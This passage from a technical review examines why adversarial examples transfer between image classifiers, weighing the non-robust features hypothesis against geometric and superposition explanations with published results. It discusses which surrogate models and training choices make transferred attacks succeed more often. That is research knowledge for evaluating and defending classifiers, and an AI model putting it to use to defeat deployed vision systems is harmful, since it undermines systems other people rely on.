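We can reproduce the rise and fall by adding a very fragile feature to the two-feature example. Feature 4 averages +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It is exactly as useful as feature 2, but a change one fifth as large reverses it. (Feature 3 was the useless measurement, which plays no part here.)

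A standard model now has weights of 1, 40 and 200 on features 1, 2 and 4. A slightly robust model, trained against shifts of 0.02 in each feature, has weights of about 1 and 33 on features 1 and 2 and drops feature 4. A very robust model, trained against shifts of 0.2, uses only feature 1.

Suppose an attacker uses each of these models to compute a perturbation of ℓ2 norm 0.2 and tries it on a standard target model that is 99.9% accurate. The target might use feature 4 too, or feature 5, which has the same statistics but is independent of feature 4.

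| Surrogate | Target's accuracy if it uses feature 4 | Target's accuracy if it uses feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Slightly robust | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| Very robust | 99.8% | 99.8% |

If the two standard models share all their features, the standard surrogate transfers best by far, in line with the plain prediction. If their most fragile features differ, the slightly robust surrogate should transfer better, because an attack on it directs the budget at feature 2, which the target uses. An attack on the standard surrogate puts nearly all of the same budget into feature 4, which has no effect on the target.

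The hypothesis can therefore fit the peak if models share moderately fragile features but not the most fragile ones. However, the original argument gives no reason to expect this, because features 2 and 4 are equally useful and standard training is supposed to reward only usefulness.

### Entangled features

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes a reason. It divides features into three types:

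- **Type A** features are robust and respond to large patterns that people can recognise, such as the shape of a dog.
- **Type B** features are non-robust and respond to small parts of those same patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.
- **Type C** features are non-robust and respond to quirks of the dataset that have nothing to do with the robust patterns.

The paper calls Type B features "entangled". A single large pattern has many small parts that predict the label about equally well, so one standard network might learn the nose while another learns the whiskers. An attack on the nose then wouldn't fool the second network. Networks have fewer alternatives when learning large patterns, so according to the paper, robust features should be more *universal*, meaning that more networks learn them.

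To show that Type B features exist, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon trained networks on their own versions of D_rand and D_det, the datasets of relabelled adversarial images. They then tested these networks on images rebuilt, using the method that produced D_R, to contain only the features of a robust network. Such images would contain nothing useful to a network that had learned only Type C features.

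| Training set | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt from a network with ε = 1/16 | Rebuilt from a network with ε = 1/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, D_rand | 46.8% | 23.3% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, D_det | 21.9% | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, D_rand | 49.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| Nine-class ImageNet, D_det | 38.3% | 23.2% | 24.4% |

The D_rand scores are well above chance, but leakage could account for part of them. D_det is the better test because its robust features are misleading, so without any Type B features, its network should score *below* chance on the rebuilt images. On CIFAR-10 it scored slightly above the 10% expected from guessing, a weak effect in the right direction. The ImageNet scores look better, but 11% may be the wrong baseline because so many of the images in that set are of dogs.

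Entanglement also fits the suggestion by Crawford and colleagues that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones.

#### Are the robust features more universal?

The paper's test of universality uses the same kind of rebuilt images. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt using another standard ResNet-50. Accuracy rose to 83.7% for images rebuilt using a network with ε = 1/32, then fell to 56.3% at ε = 1. The curve resembles the transfer results but peaks at a slightly smaller ε.

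However, the comparison favours the robust networks. As with D_R and D_NR, pictures rebuilt from a robust network look like the correct class, while those rebuilt from a standard one still look like the random photographs they started from. Some of the rise from 58.3% to 83.7% may therefore come from clearer pictures. And 58.3% is high for pictures that still look like random photographs, so it's good evidence that two standard ResNet-50s share many non-robust features.

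In their second paper, Springer and colleagues made small changes to 990 ImageNet photographs, within a budget of 16/255, so that the surrogate's second-to-last layer responded to each as it did to one of ten other photographs. They then used cosine similarity (1 means that the responses point in the same direction) to measure whether the target model's responses to the two pictures also became similar.

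| Target model | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.321 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Similarity rises and falls much as targeted transfer does. Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks may share few features, and that attacks transfer between them through a slight overlap or a few very vulnerable features. This directly challenges the claim that any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

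Changes along a row are more reliable than the absolute values, which are hard to interpret because the table has no baseline for unrelated pictures. CLIP has a similarity of 0.529 with a standard surrogate, yet targeted attacks built on that surrogate fooled CLIP only 0.4% of the time.

The drop at ε = 0 is also much smaller on CIFAR-10. For VGG16, the similarity was 0.736 with a standard surrogate and 0.749 at its highest. For DenseNet-121 the figures were 0.714 and 0.739. Standard convolutional networks seem to share far more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from CIFAR-10. (Springer and colleagues started most of their CIFAR-10 targets from ImageNet weights, which may have affected the result.)

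### Do robust models resemble one another?

If robust features are more universal, robust models should be more alike than standard ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues made this claim in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022). They found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had more similar internal representations than standard ones, even across architectures.

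In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On the full ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness under all four measures. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet, it didn't rise consistently when the networks were given ordinary images.

They also compared networks on images rebuilt from one network's features, which bears more directly on transfer. If the second network relies on different features, it won't respond to these images as the first one does. This similarity rose with robustness on every dataset, but the images rebuilt from robust networks again contained more visible content from the correct class.

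The networks' *predictions* on ordinary images became less alike as robustness increased. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the last layer, which turns features into class scores. When they replaced that layer in the most robust ImageNet networks with a newly trained one, most pairs agreed more often than standard networks did. So two models can compute similar features and still weigh them differently, and the last step of the original argument for transfer depends on how models weigh features.

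*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) tests whether two networks are unaffected by the same changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNets and VGGs were unaffected by much the same changes. But standard ResNets also closely matched one another, which suggests that standard networks can share a lot within an architecture family. Hwang and colleagues, who measured similarity by attack transfer, likewise found that changing a network's architecture affected its similarity to other networks more than changing its random initialization, learning rate or weight decay did.

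*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports the sharpest contrast, with similarity near zero between standard classifiers and positive between robust ones. For each classifier and picture, it marks every colour value +1 if raising it would noticeably raise the loss, −1 if raising it would noticeably lower the loss, and 0 otherwise. It then compares the resulting maps for two classifiers by cosine similarity, averaged over 100 ImageNet pictures. The classifiers were standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B (a newer convolutional network), ViT-B and Swin-B.

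Under a budget of 4/255, PGD fooled the standard ResNet-50 every time, but the same examples fooled the other three standard classifiers only 2.8% of the time on average. The average was 5.8% between robust classifiers. Robust targets are hard to fool even with direct attacks, so the small difference in averages understates how well examples transferred between them. Transferred examples were between 10% and 32% as successful as direct attacks on the same robust target.

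These results are evidence against widespread sharing across standard architectures, but they don't rule out sharing altogether. None of the standard pairs had the same architecture, so the most closely related standard models weren't compared. A similarity "near zero" can also be above chance when an image has 150,528 values. Two random maps of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.003, so 0.02 would be several times what we'd expect by chance.

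The study doesn't explain why slightly robust surrogates work so well on *standard* targets, either. Its maps were also nearly unrelated between robust and standard classifiers. Robust models can resemble each other without resembling standard models, and the universality argument depends on robust models resembling standard ones. The classifiers in the study were also much more robust than those with ε = 0.1, for which the evidence of overlap with standard models is strongest.

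### Batch normalisation

We can also change how much a network relies on non-robust features without adversarial training. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, argue that batch normalisation increases this reliance. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 was 95.6% accurate with batch normalisation and 92.2% without it. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25, accuracy fell to 9.2% with it and 29.2% without it.

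Two experiments with altered training sets suggest that non-robust features are responsible. In the first, which used D_rand, a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 passes through the data, while one without batch normalisation stayed at the chance accuracy of 10%.

For the second, Benz and colleagues took D_R images of one class and attacked them toward another, so that their robust features indicated the original class and their non-robust features indicated the target class. The normalised network initially followed the robust features, reaching about 80% agreement with them, and later switched mostly to the non-robust ones. Without normalisation, the network followed the robust features throughout.

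If the VGG-16 that learned so little from D_det had no batch normalisation, that may be one reason for its low score.

Networks without batch normalisation also made better surrogates. The table gives average success rates for a basic iterative attack. The averages include targets with the surrogate's own architecture where the researchers tested them.

| Dataset | Surrogate | With batch normalisation | Without |
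| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 77.4% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 51.3% | 64.5% |

The CIFAR-10 VGG16 target used batch normalisation. Adversarial examples fooled it 73.3% of the time when they came from a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation, and 99.6% of the time when they came from one without. A straightforward reading of the hypothesis predicts the opposite, because the surrogate with batch normalisation should rely on more of the same features as the target.

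Benz and colleagues say this happens because robust features transfer better. That agrees with the findings on slightly robust surrogates, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the features. A network that failed to learn from D_rand may just have been hard to train on faint signals. Batch normalisation also made the gradients change more when a little noise was added to the image, so the networks differed in smoothness too.

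### The early-stopping dispute

Benz and colleagues found that a surrogate's attacks transfer best partway through its training. Their network had relied on robust features first, so they reasoned that stopping early gives a surrogate with more robust features. *Early Stop and Adversarial Training Yield Better Surrogate Model* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes the related argument that "very non-robust features" harm transfer.

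Gubri and colleagues accept that early stopping improves transfer. On CIFAR-10, attacks made with their ResNet-50 surrogate had an average success rate of 70.2% at the surrogate's best point in training and 56.1% after full training, even though its ordinary accuracy kept improving. They dispute the explanation and tested it in two ways.

First, they trained surrogates on D_R and D_NR, the image sets rebuilt from the features of a robust network and a standard network respectively, and used them to attack ten ordinary CIFAR-10 models at different points in those models' training. If networks trade robust features for non-robust ones as they train, transfer from the D_R surrogate should fall while transfer from the D_NR surrogate rises. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked between about the 50th and 100th pass through the data and then declined.

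Second, they trained a surrogate on ordinary images and used it to attack four targets, trained on D_R, D_NR, D_rand and D_det. A surrogate that gradually acquires non-robust features should become better at attacking the last three as training continues. But the surrogate attacked all four targets best at the same point in its training.

These results are strong evidence against a simple trade between robust and non-robust features, but weaker evidence against the claim about *very* non-robust features. In the worked example, features 2 and 4 are both non-robust. A surrogate that had learned feature 2 but not yet feature 4 would transfer better to a target that used only non-robust features, as long as feature 4 wasn't one of them. The D_NR images probably contain features that vary in how fragile they are, so an early-stopped D_NR surrogate could have the same advantage. Gubri and colleagues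 couldn't train surrogates on D_rand or D_det because training was unstable.

The timing of the peak is harder for either version to explain. The researchers normally divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by ten after the 50th and 100th passes through the training data. For every target, transfer was highest between the 51st and 55th passes. When they instead made a single cut after the 25th, 50th, 75th, 100th or 125th pass, the peak moved with the cut. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

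If the network learned its features in a fixed order, it's unclear why transfer should jump whenever the learning rate falls. Smaller steps might help the network learn shared features first and fragile private ones later, but that would need its own test. Gubri and colleagues favour the explanation that training moves into sharp minima after the learning rate is cut.

Networks may still learn robust features first, even if this is not why early stopping helps. Benz and colleagues observed this order directly on images with conflicting features, while Gubri and colleagues inferred what a network had learned from how its attacks transferred.

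### What the hypothesis predicted, and what came later

The 2019 hypothesis correctly predicts that a very robust surrogate should be poor at attacking standard targets, and that making a surrogate more robust should help against robust targets. It does not predict that making a surrogate slightly robust, or removing its batch normalisation, would help against standard targets. Both changes do help, which researchers explained by adding that more robust features are shared by more models.

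The addition has had some success of its own. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* derives the advantage of robust surrogates from universality and tests it on convolutional networks. The second paper found the same advantage against transformers and CLIP, where the explanation could easily have failed. But universality doesn't predict how robust a surrogate should be, and the best level varied with the dataset, the target and the attacker's loss function. A direct test would be to build one D_det from a standard network and another from a slightly robust one. If the slightly robust network's features are more universal, a wider range of architectures should learn well from its D_det than from the standard network's.

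Gubri and colleagues found that early stopping and sharpness-aware minimization both produced better surrogates on CIFAR-10 than slight robustness did, and that sharpness-aware minimization did best. But Crawford and colleagues found that a sharpness-aware network's features were as fragile as a standard network's. If that also holds for the sharpness-aware surrogate that Gubri and colleagues used, universality through robustness can't explain why it did best.

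## Do other explanations of transfer predict shared vulnerabilities better?

Besides the non-robust features hypothesis, two other kinds of explanation attribute transfer to properties of the models. Geometric explanations are based on how the loss changes around an image, and superposition explanations on how a network packs many features into a limited number of dimensions.

### Overlapping directions

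*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measured how many perpendicular changes to a picture fool one model, and how many of those also fool another. Suppose a change of length ε must raise the loss by γ to fool the model, and the gradient has length ‖g‖. If the loss is roughly linear, the largest possible number of perpendicular directions that each raise it enough is

1/α², rounded down, where α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

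For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with changes of length 5, the researchers found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. For two convolutional networks, the figures were 15.18 and 2.24.

These numbers don't count separate features. A linear classifier that uses a single feature would also have 44 such directions if 15% of the budget were enough to fool it, because 1/0.15² is about 44. All 44 would have a small component along the same gradient. The count therefore depends heavily on how far the attack overshoots the decision boundary.

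The researchers also measured the boundaries directly. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the surrogate's. When the second network was adversarially trained, the gap was 0.63, still small compared with an attack of length 5.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that the overlap comes from the data. To attack classifiers that distinguish 3s from 7s, they moved every picture a distance of 4 toward the average picture of the other class, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. In some pictures the change is visible as a faint trace of the other digit, so the experiment is weaker evidence about imperceptible features.

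They then made the same two digits easier to tell apart by adding a pattern to two central pixels, whose values had the same sign in 7s and opposite signs in 3s. A quadratic model can learn this rule but a linear one can't. Attacks had transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time, but after the change, attacks on one no longer worked on the other. That agrees with the non-robust features hypothesis, since the models now relied on different patterns.

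### The size and direction of gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much a transferred attack should hurt. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves the picture a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. If the target model's loss is roughly linear over that distance, it rises by

Δℓ ≈ ε · S · R.

S is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to any attack. R is the cosine similarity of the two models' gradients, which is 0 if they are perpendicular.

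The formula is exact for linear models if we use the negative of the correct class's score as the loss. In the two-feature example, an attack of length 0.2 on the (1, 40) model has these effects:

| Target weights | S | R | Average score before | Fall in score | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 40) | 40.0 | 1.000 | 5 | 8.0 | 9% |
| (1, 10) | 10.0 | 0.997 | 2 | 2.0 | 50% |
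| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.005 | 84% |

The gradients of the first two models are almost perfectly aligned, so alignment alone can't predict how much damage the attack does. We also need to know how sensitive the target is and how far its score is from the boundary.

Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variance of the *surrogate's* loss at the attack point when they retrain the surrogate on different samples:

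V = E[ℓ̂²] − (E[ℓ̂])².

If V is large, the attack may exploit an accident of one training set.

They tested the three quantities on Android malware and on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 pictures for surrogates and targets. The classifiers ranged from linear models to neural networks. R had a statistically significant correlation with the damage from a transferred attack relative to a direct attack. It also correlated with the similarity of the two models' perturbations, but this is less informative because attackers compute perturbations from gradients. On the digits, surrogates with lower V transferred better.

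*RobustBlack* (2024) shows why both S and R matter. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, the gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures were very different. But attacks that included a robust surrogate still succeeded at most 12.5% of the time against the strongest defence. Adversarial training tends to shrink a model's gradients, so an attack can fail even when it is well aligned.

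### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, used geometry to explain why slightly robust surrogates transfer best. They measured a surrogate's smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, averaged over the data:

σ = E[ λ_max(∇ₓ²ℓ) ].

A small σ means that the gradient changes little as the picture moves. Their measure of gradient similarity is the same cosine as R.

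As the budget in adversarial training grows, the surrogate becomes smoother, but its gradients become less similar to the target's. Transfer first rises because of the smoothness, then falls because the gradients are less similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training lowers similarity because it trains the surrogate on images unlike ordinary ones.

They also prove a lower bound on the chance of transfer, with a penalty proportional to √(2 − 2R), which is 0 for identical gradient directions and 1.41 for perpendicular ones. But the bound uses the *lowest* R over all the data, so a single picture with badly aligned gradients can make it very weak.

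This explanation conflicts with the idea that slightly robust surrogates learn more universal features. If they did, we would expect their gradients to become more similar to the target's, at least at first. Springer and colleagues found that the models' internal responses to large changes became more similar, but a gradient describes only the response to tiny changes. Both results could be right if "shared features" means something other than aligned gradients.

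Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with four kinds of data augmentation and related changes to training, such as blending two pictures or softening the labels. All four lowered gradient similarity and made transfer worse, and the surrogates that classified ordinary pictures best were the worst for transfer. So having more useful features doesn't necessarily make a surrogate better, since it also has to share them with the target.

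A cleaner test changes the attack while keeping the surrogate fixed. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) studied the common trick of randomly resizing and padding the image before computing each gradient. They attacked four ImageNet models of different architectures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Surrogate | Average success without resizing | With resizing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
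| Robust ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Each surrogate has the same features in both columns, so the overlap between its features and the target's can't explain the difference by itself. Jiang and Chen propose that resizing distorts every surrogate's gradient but also averages out noise. A standard network's gradient is noisy enough for resizing to help, while a robust network's gradient has little noise to remove.

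Jiang and Chen also fixed a rule based on the consistency of a surrogate's gradients and used it to predict whether resizing would help or hurt on seven new ImageNet surrogates. The predictions were right, but knowing how each surrogate was trained would have predicted the results equally well. On CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, resizing changed success by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the rule was right for only three of seven surrogates. They therefore treat noise as a candidate explanation.

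The non-robust features hypothesis could accommodate this if noisy gradients spend the perturbation budget on the surrogate's quirks and resizing redirects it toward shared features. That is plausible, but the hypothesis didn't predict it, and the explanation would also have to include the surrogate's smoothness.

A surrogate's robustness cannot replace these measurements. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for every attack. With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, so these results rule out a very strong relationship but not a moderate one.

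### Are these rival explanations?

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the overlap in adversarial directions to shared non-robust features. For linear models, this is true almost by definition, because a linear model's gradient is its list of weights. Two linear models therefore have aligned gradients exactly when they weight the features in similar proportions.

For deep networks, the explanations describe different steps in the same process. The data and the training method determine which features a network learns, those features shape its gradients, and the gradients determine which attacks work. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) likewise describes vulnerability as a relation between the data, the allowed perturbations, the decision boundary and the learned features.

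Gradient alignment should usually predict transfer better than shared non-robust features do, because it's closer to the outcome. A one-step ℓ2 attack follows the surrogate's gradient, so measuring that gradient's alignment with the target's is almost the same as trying the attack. For the same reason, gradient alignment explains less. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves that an attack that works on a range of surrogates also works on targets with a low "adversarial model discrepancy" from them. This result has a similar limitation, because one version of the discrepancy is just the largest difference in average loss under attack.

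The explanations make different predictions when two models share a sensitivity that is useless for classification. Networks that memorised the same wrong labels on Nakkiran's squares might share one. If their gradients align, the geometric explanation predicts that attacks will transfer, while the non-robust features hypothesis gives no reason to expect it. Measuring transfer between networks trained on the squares would be a simple test.

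### Superposition

A layer of a neural network represents a picture as a list of numbers. ResNet-18's last hidden layer, for example, has 512 of them. A network can represent more than 512 features in such a layer by giving each one a direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. (In this literature, a feature is usually a concept that the network represents by a direction in a layer.)

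The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary pictures, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can change many features slightly, so that their interference adds up to a large effect on one class.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three classes in two dimensions. Each input is evidence for one class, and the attacker wants to change the model's prediction from class 1 to class 2.

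- In model A, the classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The best attack lowers input 1, raises input 2 by the same amount and leaves input 3 alone.
- In model B, the third direction is (1, −1)/√2 instead. The best attack now also lowers input 3, by 1.41 times as much as it changes the other two.

Both models have three features in two dimensions, but they are vulnerable to different attacks. We calculate from these directions that the cosine between the two attacks is 0.71, so each attack has 71% of the effect on the other model that a direct attack of the same length would have. This cosine is Demontis and colleagues' R, so superposition could explain *why* two models' gradients align.

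### Evidence that superposition causes vulnerability

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, and noted that superposition could arguably predict transfer as well. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Overlapping features causes less reconstruction error when the features are rarely active, so they varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

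No one knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis looked for indirect signs of it in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity using a small number of features. The approximations were more accurate for robust networks than for standard ones, which suggests that robust networks have less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images.

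Both findings are consistent with interference, but robust networks might also be easier to rebuild because they use fewer or simpler features. Gorton and Lewis didn't test transfer, but they suggest that networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images because an attack combines parts of useful computations. If so, we can't tell from success on D_det whether an attack exploits fragile patterns in the data or interference inside the network.

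### Do similar arrangements make attacks transfer?

Superposition predicts that two models share vulnerabilities if they arrange their features in similar ways. Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which each input is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. They forced small networks to compress seven classes into two dimensions, then varied how the inputs occurred together in the training data.

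| Training data | Average transfer rate between networks |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs independent | 5% |
| Inputs active in pairs | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes often active together | 98% |

When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its features differently depending on its random starting weights, but the strongest correlations between inputs led nearly every network to the same arrangement.

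The two accounts differ most clearly on the 5% result. Those networks had the same task, data distribution and architecture, and each was more than 95% accurate. From the original argument of Ilyas and colleagues, we would expect the networks to learn similar non-robust features and therefore a lot of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues could reply that the networks hadn't learned similar features, but superposition gives a reason why they hadn't and a way to measure the difference before any attack.

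A network can also learn this task without becoming vulnerable. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. The attacks on compressed networks are therefore much closer to World 1 bugs than to features of the data. Yet they transferred 98% of the time when correlations in the data pushed networks toward the same arrangement, so a shared dataset can produce shared bugs.

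### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how strongly each attack would push a picture toward classes other than its original and intended ones. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Networks trained from different random seeds had similar overlaps, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99.

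This is good evidence that interference affects what attacks look like, but not that it's the main reason the networks are vulnerable. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten lowered the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the wider network lost a larger share of its correct answers under attack. Interference in earlier layers may still matter, since the experiment controlled it only in the last layer.

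The researchers didn't report transfer rates for these classifiers, so the evidence linking arrangement to transfer comes only from the artificial task. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained transformer on CIFAR-10, the class directions were in a different, apparently random order each time, so measuring transfer between these networks could test the link. Attacks should transfer poorly if the arrangement in the last layer controls transfer, and well if shared features in the earlier layers matter more.

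### Do non-robust features cause superposition?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. On this view, adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to pack into the same space.

Elimadi tested this in the same kind of toy network, with 30 strong features scaled by 6 and 70 weak ones scaled by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Standard training removed none at two of those levels.

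The set-up makes this result less surprising. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, or about 1 or more, which is at least five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attacker could therefore easily overwhelm any weak feature, and the network lost little by ignoring it. The network also only had to reconstruct its input, so none of the features was useful for predicting a label. Elimadi shows that the two accounts can be compatible, but not that they are in image classifiers.

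### Forecasting transfer for a pair of models

Each explanation suggests a way to predict transfer from measurements made before attacking the target. Zhang and colleagues studied smoothness and gradient similarity together on the same surrogates, but the other tests in the table used different models and tasks, so they can't show which prediction is most accurate. Researchers could find out by making every prediction in advance for one large set of model pairs, then comparing them all with the same transfer rates. The set should include networks like those of Yang and colleagues, which have the same architecture but share few vulnerabilities.

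| Account | What to measure | Where researchers compared it with transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-robust features | Ordinary accuracy of the target's architecture after training on a D_det built from the surrogate | Five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 |
| Overlapping directions | Distance between the two models' boundaries along the surrogate's adversarial direction (almost a transfer test itself) | Small models for digits and malware |
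| Gradient size and alignment | S for the target, R for the pair and V for the surrogate | Small models for digits and malware |
| Smoothness and similarity | σ for the surrogate and R for the pair | Surrogates trained in different ways on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet |
| Superposition | Similarity of the overlaps between feature directions in the two models | Small networks on an artificial task |
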